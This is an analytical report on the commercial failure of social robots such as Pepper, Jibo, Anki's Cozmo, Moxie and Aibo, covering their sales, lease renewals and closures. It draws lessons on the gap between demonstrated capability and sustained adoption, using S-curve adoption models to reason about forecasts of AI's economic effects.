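# What the commercial failure of social robots teaches about forecasting AI adoption

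## What social robots are, and what counts as adoption

A social robot is a robot whose main job is to interact with people through speech, gesture or expression, rather than to do physical work. Between 2014 and 2018 several companies launched them, some as companions for the home and some as greeters for shops. One was Pepper, a wheeled humanoid 1.2 metres tall. Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese telecoms group SoftBank, introduced it in Tokyo in June 2014, and production ended in 2020, according to the encyclopedia entry *Pepper (robot)*. The robots worked on stage and drew crowds and investors' money, but few buyers kept using them.

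Anyone who forecasts the economic effect of AI has to estimate the same gap between a machine that works and a machine that people use. This requires more specific terms than "success" and "failure", which each cover several different events.

### Which robots count as social

Researchers have never settled on one definition. The interviewers for *Is it always watching?* (2025), a study of privacy worries about household robots, told their participants as much before offering a definition of their own. Bartneck and Forlizzi's version from 2004, which *The Design Space of Social Robots* (2018) quotes, requires a robot to communicate with people by "following the behavioral norms" those people expect of it. Baraka, Alves-Oliveira and Ribeiro (2019), in *An extended framework for characterizing social robots*, cast the net wider. They borrow a list of six abilities from an earlier taxonomy and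 count any robot that has at least one:

- communicating in natural language, or through lights, movement or sound
- expressing emotion or perceiving it in people
- having a distinctive personality
- modelling social aspects of humans
- learning social skills
- keeping up social relationships

Because that definition requires only one social ability, a vacuum cleaner that beeps when it gets stuck arguably qualifies. This breadth suits designers, but it is too loose for a commercial question, which depends on what the buyer is paying for. This report therefore stresses the robot's *main* job. Appearance is not a criterion, so the humanoid Nao, the robot dog Aibo and the robotic baby seal Paro all count as social robots.

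Industrial arms are at the opposite end of robotics from social robots. The standards body ISO (2021) defines a robot in general as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy", and an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes of movement, used for automation in an industrial setting. A factory can compare the price of such an arm with the value of the welds it makes.

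Robot vacuums are more closely related to social robots. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, Jurkat and colleagues, 2025), the annual survey by the industry's trade federation, groups both under consumer robots, which a layperson can set up and run without training. Within that group, indoor floor cleaning, companions and educational robots are separate classes. An owner can judge a vacuum by looking at the floor, but a companion robot's product is the interaction itself, which is worth having only as long as the owner wants more of it.

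The two kinds of consumer robot also differ greatly in sales. Suppliers sold close to 20.1 million consumer robots in 2024, 97% of them for domestic tasks, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025). Companions, educational robots, care robots and everything else made up the remaining 3%, or about 600,000 units. The federation's next annual release, in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), puts 2025 sales at almost 34.2 million, a rise of 37%. That implies 2024 sales of about 25 million, not 20.1 million. The set of suppliers surveyed changes each year, and the federation strongly discourages comparing one report with another, so the figures are more reliable for rough proportions than for trends.

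### What the robots could do around 2015

Pepper is a fairly typical social robot. The University of Hamburg's *Pepper* page lists 20 degrees of freedom in the upper body (20 independent joint movements), a base that can roll in any direction and a touch pad on the chest. The supplied software could locate a sound, recognise a face and play prerecorded gestures. In a typical encounter, the robot detected a face, turned towards it, spoke a line that a programmer had written, waved its arms to match, then waited for one of a few expected words or a tap on the screen. It could not hold an open conversation, which became possible later with generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, code or speech on request, such as chatbots built on large language models.

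Even the simple version was unreliable. *Towards a Robust Interactive and Learning Social Robot* describes a Pepper given state-of-the-art vision and speech recognition. Each sense still had limitations on its own, so the researchers combined vision, gesture and speech with input from the tablet, a mobile phone and external microphones.

There was evidence that having a body helps. Cynthia Breazeal, the inventor of the home robot Jibo, reported that people interacted with a robotic diet-and-exercise coach significantly longer than with the same coaching program on a computer. An article in The Conversation from about 2016 recounts this finding, but its author doubted the products then on the market. Pepper could greet customers, but a shop assistant also helps them find things and rings up purchases. The author asked of social robots in general, "What problems do they solve?" and found no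 convincing answer yet.

Breazeal's result, like that of nearly every test of a social robot, may also reflect the novelty effect, which is interest that arises because something is new and fades as people get used to it. A short trial can't distinguish this from lasting interest.

### Demonstration, sale, continued use, economic effect

A demonstrated capability is something a system has been shown to do at least once, under conditions its maker chose. For example, Pepper greeting an audience from a stage shows that the robot can greet people, but not how often it would succeed in a noisy shop.

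A sale shows that the buyer expected the product to be worth its price. People also buy products out of curiosity or to be seen with them, and firms buy them for trials.

From here on, adoption means continued use of a product by its intended users, whether people or firms, as distinct from purchase or trial. The usual measure is retention, the share of buyers or users who still use a product, or still pay for it, after a stated time, without which the figure means very little.

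An economic effect is a change in output, hours or costs. Economists often look for it in total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. A product can be adopted and used daily without changing productivity, as when a robot greets customers at a shop's door every morning but the shop still employs the same staff to sell the same goods.

Sales can overstate use for many technologies, not just robots. In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, Fichman and Kemerer (1999) studied information technologies that many firms acquire but few then deploy. They defined the "assimilation gap" as the difference between the pattern of cumulative acquisitions and the pattern of cumulative deployments across a population of possible adopters, according to the definition reproduced in Swanson's review of such research. They measured the gap for three kinds of software.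 It was moderate, though still significant, for relational databases and for a family of high-level programming languages, and very pronounced for tools meant to automate parts of software engineering. They recommended that researchers record when a firm deploys a technology, and cautioned against predicting an innovation's future from its sales. Households are probably no more disciplined about using the social robots they buy than these organisations were, even though the organisations had budgets to justify and were buying software for professional programmers.

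### Company, product, category

Failure also needs a careful definition. A company fails when it runs out of money or closes. A product fails when its maker withdraws it because demand is too low, or when its buyers stop using it. A category fails when no product in it gains lasting use.

A product, the company that makes it, and the wider product category can fail separately. A sound product can disappear because its maker was badly financed. A large company can drop a product and stay in business, as SoftBank did after production of Pepper stopped. And the bankruptcy of a robot vacuum maker doesn't show that people don't want robot vacuums. So a list of failed start-ups is weak evidence about a category unless it includes the reasons they failed.

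Sankaran and Knepper (2019) write in *Usability Squared* that the vast majority of new companies in the robotics boom of the 2010s failed. Most appear to have been able to build their technology, but "they were selling something that people didn't want." The founders were mostly roboticists, not experts in the trades they were selling to. Sankaran and Knepper contrast these failures with the successes of the previous three decades, namely industrial arms, warehouse robots and robot vacuums. Their position paper covers robotics in general and does not support the claim with a count of cases. Still, if they are right, a better demonstration would not have saved most of these firms.

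Category failure is the hardest of the three to establish, because a category that will never be adopted can look for years like one that hasn't been adopted yet. Gaps in the statistics make it harder. Müller and colleagues explain that the federation withholds any data point based on fewer than four observations, to protect company confidentiality. A class of robot with three surviving makers could therefore disappear from the published figures when data on its decline would be most useful. This can lead to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from successes because the failures are missing from the data.

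### Adoption lag, ceiling and the S-curve

Adoption of a product, measured for example by the share of households using it, usually follows an S-curve over time. It grows slowly in the first years, then quickly, and then levels off just below a ceiling. The ceiling is the share of possible users who will ever adopt the product. The adoption lag is the time from when a technology first becomes available to when it reaches a stated level of use. Takeoff is the point at which sales of a new product category turn from slow to rapid growth.

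MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Manager's Guide to IT Innovation Waves* calls the logistic curve perhaps the simplest form of the S-shape:

**U(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))**

U(t) is the share of possible users who use the product t years after it became available, and K is the ceiling on that share. The midpoint, m, is the year in which use reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. The rate r sets how steeply use rises, and going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years. The base of natural logarithms, e, is about 2.718.

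The formula is based on the idea that a habit spreads like an infection. Users pass it on to non-users, so growth is slow when there are few users, and slow again when few people remain who might adopt it.

Rearranging the formula gives the lag. Use reaches a level s at

**t = m − (1/r) × ln(K/s − 1)**

and this has a solution only if s is below K. For any level at or above the ceiling, the lag is infinite. "Late" and "never" are thus different quantities in the model, the first governed mainly by m and r and the second by K.

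K is almost impossible to estimate from early data. For example, two hypothetical products could both have r = 0.6, but one could end up in 80% of homes, with its midpoint in year 10, while the other stalls at 8%, with its midpoint a little after year 6.

| Years since launch | Ceiling of 80% | Ceiling of 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% | 0.19% |
| 2 | 0.65% | 0.61% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 7.3% |

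After two years, a survey couldn't distinguish a future mass product from a future niche one, because both would have the same sales, the same growth rate and probably the same excited press coverage. A forecaster who extends the early growth has to estimate the ceiling from other evidence, usually a reference class, which is the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. A home robot looks promising if the reference class is robot vacuums, but not if it is talking toys.

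The logistic curve is also a poor fit here because it only rises, while use of a product that people try and abandon rises and then falls. Cumulative sales can't fall, so a chart of total units sold will flatten into an S-curve even if every buyer has stopped using the product.

### Why the delay matters for forecasts of AI

Forecasts of AI's economic impact often start from exposure, the share of work tasks that an AI system could in principle do or speed up. Exposure is a statement about capability. To get from there to an effect by a given date, a forecaster multiplies:

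**effect by year t ≈ exposure × gain on each task × share of exposed work in which people use AI by year t**

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI can help with 40% of work and raises output by a quarter wherever people use it. Full use would raise total output by 10%. After ten years, the gain is 4% if use follows the 80% curve in the table and about 0.7% if it follows the 8% curve. Both cases assume the same AI capability and the same benefit for a worker who uses it.

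Adoption figures also depend on whether "use" means the share of people who use a technology or the share of work hours they use it for. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has presented early figures for generative AI in the United States: 40% of adults used it, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours, which translated into a rise in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These ranges imply a 25% gain in productivity for each assisted hour. Multiplying that gain by the 40% of adults, instead of by the share of hours, would give a rise of ten percentage points, more than eleven times the top of the productivity range.

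Writers disagree about how long the delay will be for AI. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor split the progress of a technology into invention, innovation (turning the invention into a useful tool) and diffusion, the social process of spreading the tool. According to a summary in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, they count most advances in generative AI so far as invention and see diffusion as still a distant goal. They expect the large economic effects to come slowly. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replies that this view is comforting but has significant flaws, and that superintelligent AI may differ from earlier technologies more than people like to admit.

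More generally, that dispute is about when demonstrated capabilities have led to continued use, how long that took, and how often it never happened. Social robots are a useful case because they had the demonstrations, the money and the publicity, and because enough years have passed since their launch to see who was still using them.

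## Pepper: the sales and leasing record

SoftBank has never published how many Peppers it sold or rented. A spokeswoman told the news agency AFP in 2021 that the company does not disclose those numbers, according to ABS-CBN News' *Japan's SoftBank suspends production of chatty robot Pepper*. Researchers have to piece together the robot's commercial history from press releases, leaked documents and remarks by a few customers.

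### The launch and the claims about emotion

On 5 June 2014, SoftBank announced Pepper as "the world's first personal robot that can read emotions" (SoftBank, 2014). SoftBank's partner was Aldebaran, a French robot maker in which it held 78.5%. The claim referred to software that estimated a person's mood from facial expression and tone of voice. SoftBank promised that people would talk with Pepper as naturally as with friends and family, and said it planned for the robot to learn from daily contact with people by the time it went on sale. It labelled all the main features it listed "planned".

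Sales of Pepper were due to start in February 2015 but began in June. By then SoftBank (2015) was advertising a robot that "has its own emotions", a much bigger claim than saying it could read other people's. Hyuga and Alpeyev (2021), in *SoftBank shelves its robot Pepper, touted as the first machine with emotions*, report that Pepper switched between emotional states too fast and unnaturally, which gave the engineers trouble and made its main selling point an obstacle.

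SoftBank offered 1,000 Pepper robots on 20 June 2015, and they sold out in one minute. Another 1,000 followed on 31 July. In February 2016 Masayoshi Son boasted that Pepper had sold out in a minute for seven months running, Quartz reported that year. Selling out a batch of 1,000 shows that there were at least 1,000 orders, but not how many more people wanted to buy one.

### From households to business leases

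The advertised price of 198,000 yen was 18% of what a buyer had to pay over three years. Under the 2015 terms, every buyer also had to take a basic plan at 14,800 yen a month and an insurance pack at 9,800 yen a month, both for 36 months, and pay a separate charge of 9,800 yen. The total was 1,093,400 yen before tax, or about $10,000 at the mid-2021 exchange rate.

Most households could not afford this, and SoftBank soon had to concentrate on businesses, Nussey reported in *SoftBank's robotics ambitions short circuit as Pepper loses power* (Reuters, July 2021). Shops and restaurants also suited the robot better than homes did, because a programmer can predict most of what happens at a shop door. SoftBank's *取扱説明書（スタッフ向け）*, a staff manual for the business version, describes a service that gives Pepper "work": receiving customers in a way that suits the workplace, collecting data as it does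 so, and speaking English and Chinese to foreign visitors when needed.

Son said in early 2016 that many more companies than expected wanted Pepper. In the United States, the robot cost $30,000, or $2,000 plus $550 a month for maintenance and software updates (Demaitre, 2025, *Aldebaran, maker of Pepper and Nao robots, put in receivership*).

### What staff used it for

SoftBank marketed Pepper as sophisticated enough for tasks that shop clerks, receptionists and translators usually handle, but reporters who visited customers in 2016 found that it did less than that.

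A waiter at Ganeza, an Indian restaurant in Tokyo, told Quartz that customers "don't really use" the restaurant's Pepper robot. During Quartz's visit, the robot was standing between the front door and the cash register with its head down when two women came up to pay. It activated and called out the greeting that Japanese restaurants use for arriving customers. One of the women laughed, bowed to it and handed her money to the human cashier.

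Fujieda, a city of about 140,000 people, also had a Pepper. "It's not there to have a conversation," Junichi Nishi, a municipal official, told The Japan Times. "We use it primarily as a tablet." He meant the touch screen on the robot's chest. Morten Paulsen, a Tokyo stock analyst at the brokerage CLSA, later told Nussey that Pepper could do very little that an iPad couldn't.

SoftBank also placed Peppers in HSBC branches to improve customer service, and First Bank in Taipei used one to welcome people at the door.

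These are anecdotes, and a reporter looking for a story about a disappointing robot will tend to find one. Still, the restaurant and the town office had both kept the robot switched on, and it did not take over any task from staff in either place.

Schools are a partial exception. SoftBank began lending Peppers to Japanese schools in 2017 to teach children programming. On an undated page, *Robot*, it reports more than 40,000 lessons in about 1,000 schools, or about 40 per school, which is real use. Pepper does little until somebody programs it, so it works reasonably well as a teaching aid but poorly as a receptionist. However, the schools in SoftBank's programme borrowed the robots, so their use doesn't show what anyone would pay for them.

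### The 2018 renewal survey

The only published figure resembling a retention rate comes from Nikkei, a Japanese business newspaper. The first business customers had signed three-year contracts in October 2015. As these ran out, Nikkei asked 27 companies whether they planned to renew, and 23 did not. The English account is *Whiz robot from SoftBank arrives as Pepper renewals lag* (2018) by Whitton, then an analyst at the market research firm ABI Research.

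Four of the 27 firms, or 15%, planned to renew. If the 27 were a random sample of Pepper's business customers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 32% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. That range is wide, but it rules out a healthy renewal rate. If half of all customers had planned to renew, a random sample of 27 would include four or fewer of them only about once in 6,400 tries.

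That reasoning depends on the sample being random, and Whitton does not explain how Nikkei chose the firms. The bias could go either way, since reporters may have sought out disappointed customers, or firms may have been reluctant to admit to a bad purchase. A company with no plan to renew may also not have decided yet. Customers who signed in the first month were probably more likely than most to want to be seen with a fashionable product.

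The 15% figure describes customers who had had the robot for three years. A later account by Demaitre misdates it to 2015, the year the contracts began, which would mean that customers rejected the robot as soon as they got it.

The firms gave several reasons. One executive said "the boom has gone", which fairly describes the novelty effect. Other reasons were that Pepper cost too much, that it took up space in the lobby, and that cheap labour or a web service could do the same job. In Whitton's account, no firm complained that Pepper had failed to do what it did in the demonstration.

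### What $550 a month had to buy

At $550 a month, a 36-month lease comes to $19,800. With the $2,000 that American customers paid at the start, it is $21,800.

The $550 monthly fee is tiny as a wage. If an hour of a receptionist's time costs the employer $15 (an invented but plausible figure), $550 pays for about 37 hours a month, or roughly 75 minutes a day. A shop that could send its greeter home 75 minutes early every day would break even on the fee.

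Pepper had to save those 75 minutes in a way that let the employer pay for less staff time. At Ganeza, someone still had to stand at the till. In Fujieda, a visitor who used the menu on Pepper's chest may have had one less question for a clerk, but a tablet on a stand would have done the same for less than a month or two of lease payments. Any time staff spent setting up or restarting the robot counts against the 75 minutes. Two of Nussey's sources said the robots "would frequently break down", which could use up a good part of the saving.

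A shop could also treat the robot as advertising. If it keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales as gross margin, it needs about $1,830 of extra sales a month, or $61 a day, to cover the fee. This is the better case for Pepper, and SoftBank makes it on the same undated page, where it advertises the robot as 1.8 times as effective as shop staff at drawing in and stopping passers-by. The figure comes from SoftBank's own campaigns and measures how many people stop, not how many buy. SoftBank adds that a member of staff should then approach the customer, so the robot creates work for the staff. That may well be profitable, but only for as long as passers-by are interested enough in a robot to stop.

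In 2016, Yoshio Matsumoto, a service-robot researcher at a Japanese national institute, thought Pepper would not last. He told Quartz that the real purpose of such robots was public relations, and he expected Pepper to end up like Wakamaru, a helper robot that Mitsubishi Heavy Industries introduced in 2005 and produced in only one run.

### The production halt and SoftBank's explanation

Foxconn built Pepper for SoftBank. SoftBank stopped production in August 2020 because unsold robots were piling up, as a spokeswoman confirmed to Hyuga and Alpeyev in June 2021. The halt was not public until Nussey reported it that month in *SoftBank shrinks robotics business, stops Pepper production*. Nussey's sources said SoftBank planned to cut about half of its 330 jobs in France and had already cut half of its smaller sales staffs in the United States and Britain. By the time SoftBank sold the French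 business in 2022, nearly half of its staff had gone.

SoftBank denied that Pepper was finished. In The Independent's *Japan's SoftBank says Pepper robot remains 'alive' and well* (2021), a spokesperson said there was "absolutely no change to our Pepper business". The company explained more fully in the AFP report that Pepper was mainly a rental service "and you don't need a lot of new units".

That argument has merit. A rental company can send a returned robot to the next customer, so it needs new ones only to replace worn-out robots or expand its fleet. A factory can therefore be idle while thousands of robots are in use. For the same reason, production figures are a bad measure of adoption for any leased product.

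But even a stable fleet eventually needs replacements. A fleet of 10,000 robots that each last five years would need 2,000 a year, and SoftBank was making none. The internal documents that Nussey saw also fit a shrinking fleet better than a stable one. Sales had fallen below 100 in some months, compared with the 1,000 a month that had sold out in 2015, and some customers were returning their robots at the end of the lease. The batteries of the robots in stock were decaying, and their tablets ran a version of Android without current security updates. According to the minutes of a meeting in Paris, SoftBank would stop selling new Peppers by 2023 at the latest and carry on with refurbished ones. The company disputed the minutes, and its robotics marketing chief told Nussey, "We will still be selling Pepper in five years."

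SoftBank could have settled the matter with a single number, the count of robots on lease.

### How many Peppers there were

The most quoted totals for Pepper are 27,000 robots made and 17,000 sold. The first figure comes from a single anonymous source of Nussey's, and other outlets repeated it. The second is Aldebaran's own, which Demaitre reported in 2025. A third count, 21,000 sold by mid-2021, appears in SoraNews24's *Goodbye Pepper, SoftBank to immediately pause production of iconic robot* (2021). It is the least reliable of the three, because SoraNews24 took it from Kyodo News by way of two other websites and also dates the production halt to June 2021, ten months after it happened.

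Pepper's parent company, SoftBank Group, gave some robots away instead of selling them. Its *Pepper Programs* lists 2,000 given to a foundation for schools in the Chinese province of Zhejiang from 2019, and over 100 donated in North America.

| What was counted | Peppers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sold by 2016 | over 10,000 | Quartz |
| Made by the end of production | 27,000 | Nussey |
| Sold by mid-2021 | 21,000 | SoraNews24 |
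| Left in stock, July 2021 | under 2,000 | Nussey |
| Given away in Zhejiang | 2,000 | SoftBank Group |
| Donated in North America | over 100 | SoftBank Group |
| Sold in total, as of 2025 | 17,000 | Demaitre |

In total, 10,000 more Peppers were made than sold. Stock and gifts account for about 4,000 of them. SoftBank's own phone shops, which the company used to prop up Pepper's early sales, could account for most of the rest. In *Aldebaran Again*, a podcast on human-robot interaction, Bartneck and Allan (2022) say the company intended to have one robot for each of 3,700 stores. That would leave about 2,000 robots, which may have been lent to Japanese schools, rented out without being booked as sales, or scrapped.

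The numbers in this reconciliation add up, but it may be wrong. If Aldebaran counted the phone-shop robots as sales to its parent, then only about 13,000 went to outside customers, and the gap needs another explanation. The figures of 21,000 sold in 2021 and 17,000 sold in 2025 also can't both be right unless they measure different things, perhaps because only one includes rentals.

If the figures from 2016 and 2025 are comparable, SoftBank made about 60% of its Pepper sales in roughly the first year. Extending that year's rate of 1,000 a month would have given a forecast of 62,000 robots sold by August 2020, more than twice the number Foxconn made.

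### Aldebaran's insolvency and Pepper today

In 2022 SoftBank sold its French robotics arm to United Robotics Group, a German company, and took a 24.9% stake in the buyer. The new owner brought back the name Aldebaran, which SoftBank had dropped. Bartneck and Allan, who had their own robots to keep running, sent the company twelve questions and waited nearly three months for a reply. The company wrote that production of Pepper was on hold and that it had enough finished robots to meet demand for the coming years. It was planning an upgraded version of Nao, Aldebaran's smaller humanoid, but had no plan yet for Pepper, and Allan thought that sounded like a death sentence.

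United Robotics Group stopped funding Aldebaran in 2024, after a year in which the French firm had an operating loss of about $29 million. Aldebaran reportedly filed for bankruptcy in February 2025 and laid off more staff in April. Deals with two prospective buyers fell through, and on 2 June a French judicial panel put the company into receivership. In July Maxvision, a Shenzhen firm that makes biometric and video identification systems, bought Aldebaran's core assets, including the rights to Nao and Pepper.

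Pepper failed as a product between 2018, when the first leases expired, and 2020, when production halted. Aldebaran's insolvency came nearly five years after the halt, too late to be treated as the market's final verdict on Pepper. It was a failure of the company, which had other products, including Nao, which had sold about 20,000 units, more than Pepper by the company's own count.

Maxvision promised to open a French subsidiary, keep the original teams and product lines, and invest mainly in education and healthcare uses, according to The Robot Report's *Maxvision buys core robot assets of Aldebaran, including Nao and Pepper* (2025). The reported plans include no date for building new Peppers. SoftBank was still offering the business version of Pepper for purchase or rent in September 2022, under the terms in its *Pepper for Biz 基本プラン利用規約* (2022). The latest launch from its sister company,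 SoftBank Robotics, is a serving robot for restaurants, which went on sale in September 2026, according to the company's *狭い店舗でも安定、止まらない。次世代配膳ロボット「Servi Q」販売開始* (2026).

Some Peppers are probably still at work. In a June 2025 comment on Demaitre's article, Carl Clement, a British developer, reported still writing software for Pepper and said the robot still had "a powerful impact" at exhibitions and events, though its tablet was slow and old. Each exhibition brings a new audience, which may be why Pepper still makes an impression there.

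### Why customers left

A company's record can establish little more than prices, dates and rough unit counts. It can't establish why customers left, because people close to Pepper give several reasons and the same figures fit them all. Nussey's sources blamed limited functions, unreliability and a culture clash between Paris and Tokyo. The firms in the Nikkei survey cited cost and the end of a boom. Vincent Clerc, who signed a comment under Whitton's article as "Maker of Pepper", blamed outside developers who underestimated the software and made applications too basic to be interesting.

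These explanations lead to different predictions about the next robot. If customers left because of the price, a cheaper Pepper would have kept them, and if they left because it was unreliable, better engineering would have. If the novelty wore off, neither change would have helped much, and the same thing will happen to any robot that people buy for its novelty. Forecasters could choose between these explanations only if SoftBank had published how many hours a day each robot was used, month by month, and how many customers stayed when it offered them a lower fee.

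## Home robots: Jibo, Kuri, Cozmo, Moxie and Aibo

Pepper cost too much for most homes, but several other companies designed robots for households from the start and charged far less. Jibo cost $899, under a tenth of what a Japanese buyer paid for Pepper over three years, and Anki's robots cost about $250. None of these cheaper robots became an ordinary household product, which suggests that price was not the only thing wrong with Pepper. They got into trouble at very different stages.

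### Jibo

Cynthia Breazeal founded Jibo in 2012. In 2014 the company took advance orders on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo and raised $3.7 million, according to *Goodnight, Sweet Bot*. Venture capitalists put in a further $73 million, according to *Jibo's goodbye* (Meekins, 2019). AlleyWatch quotes Breazeal as hoping for a robot that could "do many things for you, for many different people", unlike machines that only vacuum.

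The robot that backers received looked like a jointed desk lamp. It recognised faces, greeted people by name, leaned in when it answered a question, played music and purred when someone stroked its head. Outside developers could write new functions for it. Meekins, who had worked on several home robots that never reached the market, thought a machine that couldn't move around the house or pick anything up gave those developers too little to work with.

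Jibo was also so late that Indiegogo offered full refunds, The Robot Report wrote. The first robots shipped in September 2017, and sales to the general public began in October at $899 (Meekins gives $750, without explanation). *Goodnight, Sweet Bot* partly blames the crowdfunding. Jibo had taken money for an elaborate specification and had to build all of it, which took years and made the robot expensive. The company dropped every country except the United States and Canada. Its campaign page also showed competitors its plans, and Chinese imitators were selling knock-offs by 2016, before Jibo itself had shipped.

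Time magazine named Jibo one of the 25 best inventions of 2017. The first customers had received theirs only that September, so the award can't have taken much account of how people used the robot after the first few weeks. After spending more than $70 million in three years, the company laid off most of its staff within a year of those deliveries. In November 2018 it withdrew its business registration and sold its technology to SQN Venture Partners, an investment firm.

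Jibo would have had to sell about 81,000 robots at full price for its revenue to match its venture funding, before subtracting any costs. No reliable sales count exists. Meekins called the robot "an expensive toy" that did nothing its owner's phone couldn't do, and the analyst Morten Paulsen said much the same about Pepper and the iPad. Some owners disagreed strongly. One owner's eight-year-old granddaughter wrote the robot a farewell letter, and a Facebook group for Jibo had more than 600 members in 2019. Without a sales figure, it is unclear what share of owners the group represented.

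### Kuri

Kuri was the hit of CES, the consumer electronics fair, in January 2017. Its parent company, the German engineering group Bosch, intended it to roll around the house, stream video and recognise family members. When someone patted its head, it chirped and a light in its chest glowed. Gizmodo gives the price as $700 and reports that Bosch cancelled production in 2018 because it couldn't find long-term investors. Customers got their deposits back.

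No Kuri ever reached a customer, according to Gizmodo, so nobody knows whether it would have made sense to consumers. Later writers still count it as a robot that consumers rejected. Guy Hoffman, a researcher in human-robot interaction, groups it with Jibo and Cozmo in IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri* and concludes that this first generation "ended up not making much sense to consumers." Bosch learned that investors didn't expect to make money from Kuri. The investors may well have been right, but their refusal was a forecast, and it doesn't show what households do with a robot once they own one.

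### Cozmo and Vector

Anki avoided both of Jibo's obvious problems. Its robots reached the shops and cost about $250, and investors had reportedly put more than $180 million into the company. Cozmo, released in 2016, and Vector, released in 2018, were small enough to drive around on a desk. Vector could give its owner a fist bump and later gained Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Gizmodo saw little reason to buy one but credited Anki with strong sales.

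In March 2019, Meekins still listed Anki among the companies selling home robots. Anki shut down abruptly that spring. This upset Hoffman more than the loss of Jibo or Kuri, because people could blame those two failures on the robots' high prices.

Anki's $180 million equals the sales revenue from 720,000 robots at $250 each. But the $250 also had to cover parts, assembly and, for robots sold in shops, the retailer's margin, so Anki probably needed to sell several times that many to break even. A robot at that price can be a popular toy and still bring in too little to support a staff of roboticists.

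As with Pepper, the best evidence of continued use comes from classrooms. In comments under Meekins's article, one teaching business reported using Cozmo to teach hundreds of children to program. Dave Touretzky, who sells a programming language for the robot, called it "a terrific educational robot" and objected to the word "toy". Both had a commercial reason to defend Cozmo, but they did use it in lessons.

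### Moxie

Embodied, a company in Pasadena, California, gave its robot, Moxie, a much narrower job. Demaitre (2020) reports that Maja Matarić, a robotics professor, co-founded the company in 2016 and that it took advice from people at Disney, Pixar and The Jim Henson Company. IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* describes Moxie, which launched in 2020, as a companion for children aged roughly six to nine.

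Moxie taught a different "life skill" each week, such as kindness or empathy, through drawing, breathing exercises and reading (Dezeen, *Moxie is a smart robot companion that teaches children life lessons*). It also coached children to make eye contact and take turns, and parents could follow their progress in an app. Journalists often presented it as a partial answer to a shortage of care. Khan (2022), for example, opened *An eerily human-like robot called Moxie is helping kids’ mental health* with the statistic that one in five American children has mental health difficulties.

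This was a better commercial proposition than Jibo's, because parents already pay for this kind of help and can judge to some extent whether it works. Embodied still had trouble finding the right price. Headlines listed in Wikipedia's *Draft:Moxie (robot)* give a price of $1,500 in 2020 and $799 in 2024, with rental at $149 a month from 2021. Just over ten months' rent equaled the 2020 purchase price, so renting made sense mainly for a family that wasn't sure the child would still want Moxie the following year.

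By the end, Moxie used large language models to answer children, which neither Pepper nor Jibo could do at launch, but the business still failed. *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* (Rowlands, 2026) quotes Sara Harrison, who writes in MIT Technology Review that Moxie reached more and more homes while Embodied "still struggled to make money." The company announced in 2024 that it would close. A news report reproduced in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *How do you explain that your kid's robot friend is dying?* attributes the closure to financial difficulties and a sudden withdrawal of funding.

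### Astro and Ballie

Amazon and Samsung could pay for a home robot out of their own profits, and neither had to close if the robot disappointed.

Amazon presented Astro, a three-wheeled robot priced at $1,000, in September 2021, 53 minutes into an event about doorbells, cameras and speakers. The head of Amazon's devices business called it on stage and said it could watch over the home, play media and call for help if an elderly person had an emergency. Six months later The Star (2022) reported that Astro was hard to find and that hardly anyone was talking about it, which was strange because early buyers of gadgets usually love to post about them. Either Amazon had shipped very few robots or their owners had little to say about them.

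Astro's status is unclear. Amazon's undated recruitment page, *Consumer Robotics*, still describes the group as "the team behind Astro", but that doesn't show that anyone is buying or using the robot. Amazon is still interested in the field. In March 2026 it acquired Fauna Robotics, less than two months after the start-up introduced Sprout, a humanoid that can dance and pick up toys, according to Fortune's *Amazon buys Fauna Robotics, maker of the Sprout humanoid robot* (2026). The article's photograph shows Sprout demonstrating its dexterity in New York while a person operated it remotely. Fauna Robotics (2026) promised to keep selling the existing version of Sprout.

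Samsung first showed Ballie, a small rolling ball, in 2020 and brought new versions back to CES over the following years. At the 2025 fair, the company described it as close to release, with Google's Gemini as its AI, according to ChannelNews' *CES 2026* (2026). Heise online's *Samsung indefinitely shelves robot Ballie* gives the promised release date as the first half of 2025, while Android Authority's *Samsung’s Ballie robot rolls to a halt* (2026) gives it as that summer. Ballie was not released in either period. In January 2026, Samsung told Bloomberg that Ballie was now an "active innovation platform", meaning an internal research project.

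Samsung demonstrated its robot for six years without selling any. It avoided the word "cancelled", but by February it had taken down the page where people could sign up for launch news and was sending visitors to its ordinary projectors instead (SamMobile, 2026).

### Aibo

Sony's robot dog, Aibo, has by far the longest record. Sony started selling it in 1999 and sold more than 150,000 across a series of models before dropping the line in 2006. It launched a new model, the ERS-1000, in January 2018 and sold 20,000 in six months. Both sales figures come from the news agency AFP, in CP24's *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy ‘aibo’* (2026). Sony declined to give AFP a total for the newer model.

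The revived Aibo cost 198,000 yen in Japan (Fortune, 2017), the same as Pepper's advertised price, and like Pepper it had a paid online service. The American price was $2,899, including three years of that service, according to iFeng's *索尼宣布AI机器狗aibo ERS-1000将在日本停售* (2026). Aibo barks, cocks its head, waddles over, remembers faces and behaves as if it enjoys being petted. Sony never claimed that it would do chores, so buyers had no reason to expect them.

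On 25 June 2026 Sony announced that it would stop selling Aibo in Japan once stocks ran out, as part of a "review" of its future business. It would keep providing parts and repairs and would still market the robot in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026). TMTPost's *索尼宣布在日本停售人工智能机器狗aibo ERS-1000* reports that the online plans and the owners' app would also continue. Sony told AFP that "the aibo business will continue", without describing any new model.

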